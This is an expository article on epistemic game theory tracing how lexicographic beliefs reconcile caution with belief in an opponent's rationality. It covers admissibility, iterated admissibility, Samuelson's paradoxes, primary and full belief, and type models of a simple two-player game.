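# Common full belief in caution and rationality in games: the Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler framework and its successors

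## Caution against belief in rationality: the problem up to 1992

Common full belief in caution and rationality is a concept in epistemic game theory, which derives players' choices from explicit assumptions about their beliefs. A cautious player considers every choice of the opponent possible. A player who believes in the opponent's rationality expects only choices that serve the opponent's own interests. The two ideas conflict whenever the opponent has a foolish choice available, because a player cannot both consider that choice possible and rule it out. Since 1991 game theorists have tried to reconcile them with lexicographic beliefs, which let a player treat one hypothesis as infinitely less likely than another without ruling it out. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) presented a theory of this kind, and much later work responds to it.

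In their handbook survey *Epistemic Game Theory*, Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015) describe the purpose of such theories. An analyst who knew a player's beliefs in full could compute the player's best choice. The interesting case is when the analyst knows only that the beliefs meet certain conditions, and wants to know what those conditions alone imply about play.

### Games, best replies and dominance

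A finite two-player game in normal form consists of two players, here Ann and Bob, a finite list of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every pair of strategies. Ann and Bob choose without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs are utilities, so a player who is unsure what the opponent will do ranks strategies by expected utility, which is the sum of the payoffs against each opposing strategy, weighted by the probability the player assigns to it. A strategy is a best reply to a belief if no other strategy has higher expected utility under that belief. A mixed strategy is a randomization over the listed strategies, which are called pure. Dekel and Siniscalchi assume that players choose pure strategies, and mixed strategies serve below mainly as a standard of comparison.

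One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one opposing strategy. The dominating strategy may be mixed. For example, if one strategy always gives Ann 1, a second gives her 3 or 0 depending on Bob's choice, and a third gives her 0 or 3 in the same two cases, then tossing a fair coin to choose between the second and third strictly dominates the first, because her expected payoff is 1.5 whatever Bob chooses. A strategy is admissible if no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it.

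Both kinds of dominance can be characterized exactly in terms of beliefs. A strategy is strictly dominated if and only if it is not a best reply to any belief. The less obvious direction is that a strategy that is never a best reply must be strictly dominated. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, gives a short proof adapted from David Pearce's 1984 work. Suppose Ann has a strategy *s* that is never a best reply. Consider an auxiliary game in which Ann's payoff is her original payoff minus what *s* would have given her, and Bob's payoff is the negative of Ann's. This game has an equilibrium. Ann's equilibrium payoff is above zero, because *s* is not a best reply to Bob's equilibrium strategy and she can therefore improve on it. Bob's equilibrium strategy minimizes her payoff, so no other choice of his can bring it down to zero. Ann's equilibrium strategy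 therefore does better than *s* against everything Bob can do.

The corresponding fact for weak dominance is that a strategy is admissible if and only if it is a best reply to some belief that gives every opposing strategy positive probability. The proof that such a best reply is admissible takes one line, as in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). If one strategy weakly dominates another, the payoff differences in its favor are never negative and at least one is positive. Under a belief that gives every opposing strategy positive probability, the expected difference is therefore positive, so the dominated strategy cannot be a best reply. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) contains a version of this step for games with private information.

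To prove the other direction, we start with an admissible strategy and list, for every alternative, including mixed ones, how much the alternative's payoff differs from the original's against each of Bob's strategies. Admissibility means that any list with a positive entry also has a negative one. Because the game is finite, the lists and all their positive multiples form a closed cone with flat sides. This cone doesn't intersect the set of lists whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one, so a plane separates the two sets. The coefficients that determine the plane's direction are all positive, and after rescaling they are probabilities under which no alternative has a higher expected payoff than the original strategy. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, credit the result to Pearce, to van Damme, and to Gale and Sherman.

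This equivalence connects admissibility with caution. A player who avoids weakly dominated strategies behaves like someone who rules out none of Bob's strategies. Some of those strategies can have odds of a billion to one against them, as long as none has probability zero.

### Common belief in rationality

Suppose next that Ann is rational, believes that Bob is rational, believes that Bob believes she is rational, and so on without end. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies Ann could then play and called them rationalizable. Bernheim assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that everyone obeys Savage's axioms for choice under uncertainty.

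The reasoning proceeds in rounds. A rational Ann plays a best reply to some belief. If she also believes Bob is rational, she assigns probability one to the set of his strategies that are best replies to some belief. If she believes that Bob reasons in the same way about her, she can discard more of his strategies, and in a finite game the process stops. By the first equivalence above, each round deletes exactly the strictly dominated strategies. With two players, the rationalizable strategies are therefore those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. With three or more players, Bernheim's original definition can leave fewer, because he required a player to treat the opponents' choices as independent.

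Rationalizability is weaker than Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other player's actual strategy. In Bernheim's example, each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both play their second. Both players' first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because they justify one another in a cycle. The fourth strategies are not, because Ann's makes sense only if Bob might play his fourth, and no belief about Ann justifies Bob playing it.

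Bernheim found it "somewhat troubling" that weakly dominated strategies could be rationalizable, and illustrated this with a game suggested by Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive integer. The player with the lower number wins 1 from the other, and neither wins anything if the numbers are equal. Naming 1 weakly dominates every other choice, and Bernheim thought it was the only choice that made sense. Yet every integer is rationalizable, because 7 is a best reply to 8, which is a best reply to 9, and so on. Bernheim accepted that naming 7 is rational for a player who is completely certain that the opponent will name something higher, but he objected that "such certainty seems implausible."

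Bernheim required each player to give every pure strategy at least a small minimum probability, made this restriction common knowledge, and then let the minimum shrink to zero. Pearce likewise proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players known to be "cautious" as well as rational. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, showed that a version of Pearce's concept amounts to repeatedly removing all strictly dominated strategies and some of the weakly dominated ones. Bernheim's method gives the right answer in the integer game after a small adjustment for its infinite strategy sets. But it does not describe a player who is both cautious and certain of the opponent's rationality, because the player allows for mistakes at every positive minimum and is no longer cautious at the limit of zero.

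### Iterated admissibility

A more direct approach repeats the argument for rationalizability with weak dominance in place of strict dominance. The resulting procedure, iterated admissibility, deletes all weakly dominated strategies of both players at once, then all strategies that are weakly dominated in the smaller game, and so on until no more can be deleted. It is natural to suppose that common knowledge of admissibility amounts to this procedure, and some authors did.

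The instruction to delete everything at once matters. If a strategy is strictly dominated, it remains so when the opponent has fewer strategies, and repeated strict deletion therefore ends in the same place in whatever order one proceeds. Weak dominance can rest on a single opposing strategy, and can vanish along with it. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, a paper that appeared in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* the following year, gives this example, with Ann's payoff first:

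| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Top strictly dominates Ann's other two strategies, Middle and Bottom. The result depends on the order in which they are deleted, even though nothing about the players changes. If both are deleted together, Bob is indifferent between Left and Right, so both survive. If Middle is deleted first, Left weakly dominates Right against Top and Bottom, and Ann gets 3. If Bottom is deleted first, Right weakly dominates Left, and Ann gets 2.

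Simultaneous deletion removes the ambiguity by convention, but it leaves a second puzzle, which Asheim and Dufwenberg (1996), in *Admissibility and Common Knowledge*, illustrate with another small game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up weakly dominates Down, so the procedure deletes Down first. Bob now prefers Left, which does better than Right if Ann plays Middle and equally well if she plays Up, so the procedure deletes Right. Middle then pays Ann less than Up, and the procedure deletes it too. Bob preferred Left because Ann might play Middle, but she ends up playing neither Middle nor Down. The procedure in effect makes him regard Down as less reasonable than Middle only because it deleted Down earlier. Asheim and Dufwenberg call that inference "at best" questionable, and common knowledge of admissibility does not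 seem to support it.

Samuelson points to a third puzzle. The procedure first has players assume that the opponent might do anything, but later has them rule out some of the opponent's choices.

### The conflict in Game 1

The third puzzle appears in its simplest form in Game 1, which Liu (2018), in *Characterizing Assumption of Rationality by Incomplete Information*, takes from a 2012 textbook by Andrés Perea. Ann chooses A or B and Bob chooses C or D.

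| Game 1 | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bob gets 1 from D and 0 from C whatever Ann does, so D strictly dominates C and a rational Bob plays D. For Ann, A weakly dominates B because A gives her 1 and B gives her 0 against C, and the two are equal against D.

Let p be the probability that Ann gives to C. Her expected utility is p from A and 0 from B. If she is cautious, p is positive and she chooses A. If she is certain that Bob is rational, p is zero and she is indifferent between A and B. Since p cannot be both positive and zero, no ordinary probability measure makes Ann both cautious and certain that Bob is rational. If p is one in a million, she still chooses A, but she is only nearly certain that Bob is rational.

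Belief in the opponent's rationality has content only if it excludes some strategy, but a cautious player excludes none. This conflict does not depend on the particular payoffs, and higher-order beliefs cannot remove it because it already arises in the first round of reasoning.

Economists and political scientists rely heavily on weak dominance to analyze games they use regularly, so the conflict matters even though it makes no difference in Game 1, where Bob will play D and Ann will get nothing either way. Brandenburger and colleagues mention the sharp predictions of weak dominance in applied games as one reason to want a foundation for it. Three textbook cases show how the conflict arises in such games.

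Three voters choose between two proposals by majority, and all three prefer the first. Everyone voting for the second is a Nash equilibrium, because no single vote changes the result. Weak dominance excludes this equilibrium, because a vote matters only when the other two voters split, and then a vote for the preferred proposal is better. But a voter who is certain that the other two will sensibly vote for the first proposal is also certain that they will not split, and so is indifferent between the two votes.

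In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Bidding one's true value weakly dominates every other bid. No bid is strictly dominated if bids can range from zero to some figure above both values, since any positive bid is a best reply to a bid of zero, and zero is a best reply to a bid above one's own value. Suppose the object is worth 5 to Ann and 10 to Bob. In one equilibrium Ann bids 12 and Bob bids 0, so the object goes to the person who values it less. Ann's bid is safe only because she is certain that Bob will not bid an amount such as 8, which would make her pay more than the object is worth to her.

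*Price competition.* In Bertrand's model, two firms with the same unit cost set prices, and the customer buys from the cheaper one or splits the order if the prices are equal. Suppose the cost is 2 and prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10, the most the customer will pay. Every price earns zero profit against a rival who charges 2, so strict dominance again removes nothing. Iterated admissibility first removes 2, which never earns a profit, and 10. It then removes the highest remaining price in each round until both firms charge 3. In each round, the case for undercutting depends on the chance that the rival charges one of the highest remaining prices.

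### Samuelson's results and the responses to them

Samuelson asked whether it could be common knowledge that players apply admissibility. In his model, a state of the world fixes the set of strategies from which each player chooses, and each player has some information about the state. A player who applies admissibility chooses from exactly the strategies that are admissible against whatever the player thinks the opponent might do. It can be common knowledge that both players do this if there is a pair of sets, one for each player, such that each contains exactly the strategies admissible against the other. Samuelson called such a pair consistent.

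Game 1 has one, in which Bob's set is D alone and Ann's set is A and B, because both are admissible against D. Common knowledge of admissibility is therefore possible in Game 1, but only if Ann gives up the caution that made her prefer A. The result also differs from iterated admissibility, which deletes B and C together in the first round and leaves A and D.

In another of Samuelson's games there is no consistent pair at all:

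| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

If Right is possible, only Top is admissible for Ann. If Ann plays Top, only Left is admissible for Bob. If Bob plays only Left, Top and Bottom give Ann the same payoff, so both are admissible. If both are possible, Bob may play Right, and the cycle repeats. Samuelson proved that a weaker condition, which allows several possible sets for each player, also fails here. Because common knowledge of admissibility requires this condition, admissibility cannot be common knowledge in this game.

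Other games have too many consistent pairs. Suppose each player has two strategies. The first has a payoff of 3 if the opponent plays their first strategy and 1 if they play their second. The second has payoffs of 3 and 0 in the same cases. The first weakly dominates the second, so one would expect both players to choose it. But if Ann knows that Bob will play his first strategy, her second is as good as her first. There are two consistent pairs, and in each, one player plays only the first strategy while the other may play either. The pair in which both play only the first strategy, and both know it, is not consistent.

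One objection is that Samuelson requires too much by insisting that a player's set contain *all* the admissible strategies. If the set only had to exclude inadmissible ones, Top and Left would form a consistent pair in the game that otherwise has none. Samuelson considered this and replied that strategies would then be left out for some reason other than admissibility, when he wanted to find the implications of admissibility. He added that the problem of multiple answers would remain in any case. His reply is fair given his question, but the outright contradiction still depends on how one models a choice set.

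The version that Brandenburger and colleagues took from his paper does not depend on common knowledge. They use a game similar to the one in the last table, in which Bob plays Left if he thinks both of Ann's strategies are possible. If Ann is rational in the sense that includes admissibility, she should give positive probability to both Left and Right. But if she thinks Bob is rational, she should apparently give probability one to Left. These requirements conflict in the same way as in Game 1.

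Samuelson was not surprised by his results. The usual reason for admissibility is that a player cannot be entirely certain what an opponent will do, and knowledge, as he used the word, is stronger than belief with probability one. He left open whether to give up admissibility or common knowledge, but suggested common knowledge. Dekel and Fudenberg had already taken a step in that direction by letting players have small doubts about each other's payoffs, which can overturn weak dominance but not strict dominance. They found that rationality then justifies one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones, but no further deletions. In Game 1 this leaves Ann with A and Bob with D, but Ann is no longer quite certain that Bob prefers D.

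## Lexicographic beliefs and what it means to believe an event, from 1991

Dekel and Fudenberg eased the conflict between caution and belief in rationality by letting players doubt each other's payoffs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, changed the theory of belief instead. They wanted decision makers to avoid weakly dominated actions and to have meaningful preferences after any event, even an unexpected one. Ordinary expected utility theory guarantees neither, because what happens in an event of probability zero does not affect expected utility. Conditional on such an event, all actions are equally good. Giving every event positive probability would solve this, but Blume and colleagues thought it too restrictive, because it excludes pure-strategy equilibria, in which each player is certain of the other's strategy.

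### Weakening the Archimedean axiom

Their model follows a framework that Anscombe and Aumann proposed in 1963. The set of states is finite, and an act gives the decision maker a lottery over consequences in each state. When Ann plays a game, the states are Bob's strategies, and each of her own strategies is an act. She maximizes expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these are that she ranks all acts consistently, that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportions does not change their ranking, that she is not indifferent among all acts, and that she ranks lotteries the same way in every state that matters to her.

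The fifth is the Archimedean axiom. Suppose Ann prefers act f to act g, and g to act h. The axiom requires that she still prefer f to g if f comes with a small enough chance of getting h instead, and that she still prefer g to h if h comes with a small enough chance of getting f instead. Blume and colleagues kept this requirement only for preferences within a single state. Ann must still weigh consequences against each other in each state, but she can refuse a loss in one state however large the gain in another.

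They proved that preferences satisfy the weakened axioms exactly when a utility function u and a finite sequence of probability measures p₁, …, p_K represent them in the following way. For each act f and each measure, one computes the expected utility

U_k(f) = Σ p_k(ω) u(f(ω)),

where the sum runs over all states ω. This gives a list (U₁(f), …, U_K(f)). Ann prefers f to g if f has the higher number at the first place where their lists differ, and she is indifferent if the lists are identical. Dictionaries order words by the same rule, which is why Blume and colleagues call the sequence a lexicographic probability system. This is the lexicographic belief that the rest of the theory uses. Ordinary expected utility is the case with one measure, and the sequence never needs more measures than there are states.

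### Ann's choice in Game 1

In Game 1, A pays Ann 1 against C and 0 against D, while B always pays her 0. Liu gives Ann the belief "D first, C second": the first measure assigns probability one to D, and the second assigns probability one to C. Her expected utilities are:

| | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Ann's choices tie under the first measure, so she uses the second to break the tie and chooses A. She acts as a cautious player should, although her first hypothesis is that Bob makes his only rational choice.

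An ordinary belief with one chance in a million on C leads to the same choice here, but the two beliefs can lead to different choices when the payoffs change. Suppose B's payoff against D were 0.01 and A's payoff against C were a million. With a probability of one in a million on C, A has an expected utility of 1 and remains the better choice. With the lexicographic belief, the lists are (0, 1,000,000) for A and (0.01, 0) for B, so Ann chooses B. Under this belief, payoffs against C matter only when the payoffs against D are tied.

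This tie-breaking ensures admissibility in general, provided that every strategy of Bob's has positive probability under at least one measure. A weakly dominating strategy then does at least as well as the dominated one at every level, and strictly better at the first level that gives positive probability to a strategy of Bob's against which it has a higher payoff. Blume and colleagues obtain the condition on Bob's strategies by strengthening the last of the four axioms above to apply to every state, so that no state is irrelevant to her.

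Their example is a die that may land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first measure gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the 12 edges probability 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. A decision maker who values each dollar equally prefers the first bet if v is more than 1 and the second if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first measure, and she prefers the second bet because it also pays on the edges. No value of v makes her indifferent, although some value would under ordinary expected utility. She ignores the eight corners because both measures give them probability zero. If a third measure gave each corner probability 1/8, she would consider the corners, but only when the first two measures left a tie.

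### "Infinitely more likely"

In the die example, landing on a given face is infinitely more likely than landing on a given edge. *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2018) defines this relation in terms of the measures. A player deems one possibility infinitely more likely than another if, at the first level where either has positive probability, only the former does. Two faces of a loaded die with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 do not meet this definition, because both have positive probability at the first level.

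Blume and colleagues define the relation by preferences instead. An event S is infinitely more likely than a disjoint event T if every strict preference that Ann has conditional on S remains when she also considers T, whatever the acts pay in T. For single states this agrees with the definition by levels, but for larger events it can differ, as another of their examples shows. The first measure gives a coin probability 1/2 each of landing heads and tails, and the second gives it probability 1/2 each of landing heads and on its edge. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but the event "heads or tails" is not. Suppose one bet pays 2 on heads and another pays 1 on heads or tails. Both have expected utility 1 under the first measure. Under the second, the heads bet has expected utility 1 and the other has 1/2, so Ann prefers the heads bet. If the other bet also pays 2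 when the coin lands on its edge, its expected utility under the second measure rises to 1.5 and her preference reverses. This happens because heads has positive probability under both measures.

### Three ways to believe an event

A player with a single probability measure p believes an event E if p(E) = 1. A lexicographic belief has several measures, so a definition of belief must specify which of them give E probability one. A player has *primary belief* in E if p₁(E) = 1, and *full belief* in E if p_k(E) = 1 for every k. A player who fully believes E does not deem the complement of E possible.

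For example, Ann's beliefs about three states x, y and z could consist of a first measure (1/2, 1/2, 0) and a second measure (0, 0, 1). She primarily believes the event {x, y} because the first measure gives it probability one, but she does not fully believe it because the second gives it probability zero.

The difference affects Ann's choices. Suppose one bet pays 10 in states x and y and nothing in z, and another pays 10 in all three states. Their expected utilities are (10, 0) and (10, 10) respectively, so Ann prefers the bet that pays in every state, solely because of its payoff in z. If the second measure were (1, 0, 0), she would fully believe {x, y}, both bets would have expected utilities (10, 10), and she would be indifferent.

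Suppose the bet that pays in all three states now costs 0.01. Under the original belief its list becomes (9.99, 9.99), and Ann prefers the other bet, with (10, 0). She will accept free insurance against z but won't pay for it. We can therefore test primary belief by Ann's choices alone. She primarily believes E exactly when she prefers every sure gain, however small, to every prize that she receives only if E is false. If the first measure gives not-E probability zero, the prize is worth nothing at the first level, so she prefers the sure gain. If it gives not-E a positive probability q, she prefers the prize to any sure gain smaller than q times the prize.

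The test for full belief is stricter and comes from Leonard Savage's theory of choice. An event is Savage-null for Ann if she is indifferent between any two acts that agree outside it. She fully believes E exactly when not-E is Savage-null. Blume and colleagues include this equivalence in their main theorem. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) gives a short proof that also covers infinite sets of states.

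If every measure gives E probability one, two acts that agree on E can differ only on not-E, which has probability zero under every measure. They therefore have the same expected utility at each level, and Ann is indifferent between them. Now suppose that some measure gives not-E positive probability, and let p_k be the earliest that does. Compare a bet that pays 1 if E is false with a bet that never pays. Both have expected utility zero at every level before k. At level k, the first has positive expected utility and the second has zero, so Ann strictly prefers the first. The bets agree on E, so not-E is not Savage-null.

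If Ann fully believes E, and F contains E, then she also fully believes F, because every measure gives E, and therefore F, probability one. If she fully believes both E and F, then she fully believes that both are true, because every measure gives probability zero to not-E and to not-F, and therefore to their union. The same argument works for any countable list of events, because a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. Common full belief needs this extension because it combines an infinite list of conditions.

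Primary belief and probability-one belief have the same properties, since each depends on a single measure. If a lexicographic belief has only one measure, the first measure is the only measure, so all three notions coincide. Extending the theory of rationalizability to lexicographic beliefs therefore requires choosing among notions that ordinary probability does not distinguish. Some later authors proposed alternatives to primary and full belief, such as assumption, cautious belief and weak belief. Assumption, which requires E to be infinitely more likely than not-E, lacks the first property, because a player can assume an event without assuming a larger one.

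In Game 1, Ann's belief "D first, C second" means she has primary belief that Bob plays D. Full belief would require both measures to assign probability one to D. She would then be indifferent between A and B, and the same conflict between caution and belief in rationality would return. Brandenburger and colleagues note this problem with the customary definition of belief, under which the contrary of what Ann believes is Savage-null. A cautious Ann cares what she would get if Bob played irrationally, so Bob's irrationality cannot be Savage-null for her.

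### Infinitesimal probabilities

A lexicographic belief can also be written as a single measure whose values include infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. In Game 1, let D have probability 1 − ε and C have probability ε, where ε is infinitesimal. A then has expected utility ε and B has expected utility zero, so Ann chooses A. If B gave her utility 0.01 against D and A gave her utility one million against C, she would choose B, since a million times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal.

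Blume and colleagues proved that preferences with a lexicographic representation in which no state is Savage-null also have a representation of this kind. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives the general conversion. Three measures p₁, p₂ and p₃ become

(1 − ε − ε²)p₁ + εp₂ + ε²p₃.

Because ε² is infinitesimal relative to ε, the third measure matters only when two bets tie under the first two. The choice of infinitesimal does not affect the ranking of bets with ordinary payoffs. Halpern calls two representations equivalent if they rank all such bets the same way, and proves that on a finite set of states every lexicographic belief has an equivalent infinitesimal measure, and vice versa. This result is slightly stronger than the theorem of Blume and colleagues, which leaves open whether the infinitesimal measure might have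 to change with the decision maker's utility function.

After the conversion, Ann fully believes an event if its probability is exactly one, and primarily believes it if its probability is one or infinitesimally less. In any particular finite game, an ordinary small number can replace ε, because it has to preserve only finitely many comparisons between strategies. No single ordinary number works for all games, as the version of Game 1 with a payoff of a million illustrates.

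On infinite sets of states, infinitesimal measures are more general than lexicographic beliefs. Suppose someone draws a natural number at random and every number has the same infinitesimal probability ε. A set of two numbers is then twice as likely as a single number. Halpern shows that no lexicographic belief is equivalent to this measure. Such a belief would need a level at which all the numbers had the same positive probability. If that probability were greater than 1/N, N of the numbers would together have a probability greater than one. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, also cite fair infinite lotteries as a reason to look beyond standard probability theory. Halpern points out that even a finite game leads to an infinite set of states once a model includes every belief the players might hold about each other.

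### Conditional probabilities and full belief in philosophy

Another alternative takes conditional probability as basic. A conditional probability system specifies the probability of one event given another, even if the latter has probability zero beforehand. A lexicographic belief yields such a system if the probability of V given U is calculated by conditioning the first measure that gives U positive probability. In Game 1, C has probability zero at first, but probability one given that Bob does not play D.

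Halpern shows that, on a finite set of states, this rule matches lexicographic beliefs one to one with conditional systems, provided that no state has positive probability under more than one measure. If the measures overlap, the rule can lose information. Suppose the first measure gives each of two states probability 1/2, and the second measure gives probability 1 to the first state. Ann then slightly prefers a bet that pays 1 on the first state to a bet that pays 1 on the second, but she prefers the bet on the second state if it pays any more than 1. No conditional system produces these preferences, because it can represent the two states here only as equally likely.

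The two theories also use their probabilities differently. Blume and colleagues compare theirs with that of Roger Myerson, who gives the decision maker a separate preference relation for each event she might learn. Myerson's preferences need not satisfy admissibility. In Game 1, Ann's preference before she learns anything would depend only on her probability-one belief in D, so she would be indifferent between A and B. In the lexicographic theory, the unlikely hypothesis already counts when she chooses. Dekel and Siniscalchi note another difference in games where players move in turn. If Ann expects one of Bob's three moves, a conditional system gives her a belief after each of the other two without ranking those surprises, whereas a lexicographic belief puts all its measures in order.

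Philosophers use the term "full belief" in another sense. Equating full belief with probability one leads to a version of the lottery paradox. If a point is drawn at random from a line segment, each point has probability one of not being drawn, yet some point will be drawn, so a person who believed every proposition that has probability one would have beliefs that cannot all be true. In 1995 Bas van Fraassen addressed this by starting from conditional probabilities. On van Fraassen's account, a person fully believes whatever follows from a core proposition, every part of which is, in the terms used here, infinitely more likely than anything outside it. In the example with x, y and z, {x, y} is such a core, so van Fraassen would count it as a full belief, although Ann deems z possible and game theorists would say that she only primarily believes {x, y}. Full belief in the game theorists' sense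 is closer to what van Fraassen calls a priori, where the person cannot even suppose the contrary.

### Whether the measures may overlap

Whether the measures should overlap is now disputed. Blume and colleagues treat lexicographic beliefs without overlap as a special case, which they call lexicographic conditional probability systems. Under the corresponding axiom, the states are divided into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next, and the usual Archimedean axiom holds within each group. The measures are then easy to interpret, because the first is Ann's initial belief and each later one is what she would believe on learning that all the states covered so far are false. The restriction also removes the difficulty in the coin example, since one event is infinitely more likely than another whenever all its states come at earlier levels than the other's. Brandenburger and colleagues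 adopted the restriction in 2008.

Dekel and colleagues see no good reason to rule out overlapping hypotheses. They object that the axiom merely restates the absence of overlap in the language of preferences. They also find overlap natural, because someone can be confident that a coin is fair and keep in reserve the hypothesis that it is biased toward heads. Their third objection is that the restriction can hold for a belief about several things at once but fail for the part about one of them. Suppose that two players each choose A, B or C. An observer's first hypothesis is that each independently picks A or B with equal probability. The second is that one picks A and the other picks C, with either player equally likely to be the one who picks A. No pair of choices has positive probability under both hypotheses. But for either player alone, the probabilities of A, B and C are (1/2, 1/2, 0)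 under the first hypothesis and (1/2, 0, 1/2) under the second, so the hypotheses overlap at A.

Blume and colleagues considered removing overlaps between the measures by adding states. In the coin example, heads from an honest toss and heads from a dishonest toss that always gives heads would become separate states. The first measure would cover honest heads and tails, and the second would cover dishonest heads and the edge. But if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so no choice could reveal the probabilities assigned to them. They therefore did not think the special case without overlaps could replace the general theory.

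Some overlaps are harmless, because preferences do not determine the later measures uniquely. In the example with x, y and z, replacing the second measure (0, 0, 1) with (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) leaves every preference unchanged. The new measure is an equal mixture of the original two, and if two options tie under the first measure, its share of the mixture adds the same amount to both. The overlap in the coin example cannot be removed by changing the mixture in this way, because heads still has probability 1/2 after some of the first measure is mixed into the second.

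Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, finds that this lack of uniqueness creates a problem when players have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Uncountably many sequences of measures can represent Bob's preferences. If Ann treats each sequence as a separate possibility, her own measures may avoid overlap only because they refer to different descriptions of the same preferences. Lee argues that interpreting later measures as conditional beliefs is then much less appealing.

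Full belief does not depend on how this dispute is settled. An event with probability zero under every measure still has probability zero after any mixing, and the test by Savage-null events applies with or without overlap. The dispute does matter for assumption, because whether an event is infinitely more likely than its complement can depend on overlap.

### Full belief about Bob's beliefs

Game theorists use types to describe what Ann thinks Bob believes. A type is a label for a player's whole belief, including beliefs about the other player's beliefs. Ann's measures then assign probabilities to pairs consisting of a choice and a type for Bob. In Liu's model of Game 1, each player has one type. Ann's first measure gives probability one to Bob's type paired with choice D, and her second gives probability one to that type paired with C. Bob's first measure gives probability one to Ann's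 type paired with choice A, and his second gives probability one to that type paired with B.

Liu calls a type cautious if, for every opponent type it deems possible, it deems each of the opponent's choices possible in combination with that type. Both types in this model are cautious. Ann deems only one type of Bob's possible, so she fully believes that he has that type's beliefs, and therefore that he is cautious. But only D is optimal for that type, and because Ann is cautious she also deems C possible, so she has only primary belief in his rationality.

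Brandenburger and colleagues require more than caution. A rational player's beliefs must have full support, meaning that the player rules out no part of the set of choice-type pairs. If that set is finite, the player deems every pair possible and can fully believe only what is true of all of them. The player can then fully believe that Bob is cautious only if every type of Bob's in the model is cautious.

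## Common full belief in caution and in the opponent's rationality, 1992 to 2012

In 1992 Adam Brandenburger used lexicographic beliefs to describe players who are cautious and still believe in each other's rationality. In the now standard form of his solution, each player fully believes that the opponent is cautious but only primarily believes that the opponent is rational. To state this solution exactly, we need a model of what Ann thinks Bob believes, what she thinks he believes about her beliefs, and so on.

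### Types and n-fold full belief

A finite lexicographic epistemic model has finitely many types for each player and gives each type a joint lexicographic belief about the opponent's choice and type. Separate beliefs about choice and type may not determine whether a player considers the opponent rational. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose C or D, and equally likely to be of a type that prefers C or of a type that prefers D. She considers him rational if she thinks each type chooses what it prefers, but not if she thinks each chooses the opposite.

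Such a model contains beliefs of every order. Ann's type specifies a belief about Bob's types, and each of Bob's types specifies a belief about Ann's choice and type. These determine what Ann believes about Bob's belief about her choice, and so on.

Caution also requires Ann to deem each of Bob's choices possible with every type of his that she considers possible. Perea's lecture slides *Epistemic Game Theory Part 2* (2019) give an example in which Ann's belief includes all of Bob's choices but she is not cautious. Bob can choose D, E or F, and his type can be β or β′. Ann's first measure gives probability 1 to D with β. Her second gives probability 2/3 to E with β′ and 1/3 to F with β. She is not cautious because she deems type β possible but rules out that this type chooses E.

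Liu defines n-fold full belief in a property P of types, such as caution, step by step:

- A type expresses 0-fold full belief in P if it has P.
- A type expresses (n + 1)-fold full belief in P if it deems possible only opponent types that express n-fold full belief in P.
- A type expresses common full belief in P if it expresses n-fold full belief in P for every n.

Perea numbers the levels from 1, so his 1-fold full belief is Liu's 0-fold. The following model of Game 1, with three types for Ann and two for Bob, shows how a type can satisfy one level of full belief in caution but not another.

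| Type | First measure | Second measure | 0-fold | 1-fold | 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | D with b₁ | C with b₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann's a₂ | D with b₁ | none | no | yes | yes |
| Ann's a₃ | D with b₂ | C with b₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Bob's b₁ | A with a₁ | B with a₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob's b₂ | A with a₂ | B with a₂ | yes | no | yes |

Type a₂ is not cautious, because it rules out C. Type b₂ is cautious, but it deems only a₂ possible and so believes that Ann is not cautious. Type a₃ is cautious and fully believes that Bob is cautious, but it does not fully believe that Bob fully believes that Ann is cautious. Only a₁ and b₁ express common full belief in caution.

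In a finite model, one can test for common full belief more quickly by drawing an arrow from each type to every opponent type that it deems possible. A type expresses common full belief in P exactly when it and every type reachable from it along the arrows have P. The arrows from a₃ lead to b₂ and then to a₂, so a single careless type two steps away is enough to rule out common full belief in caution.

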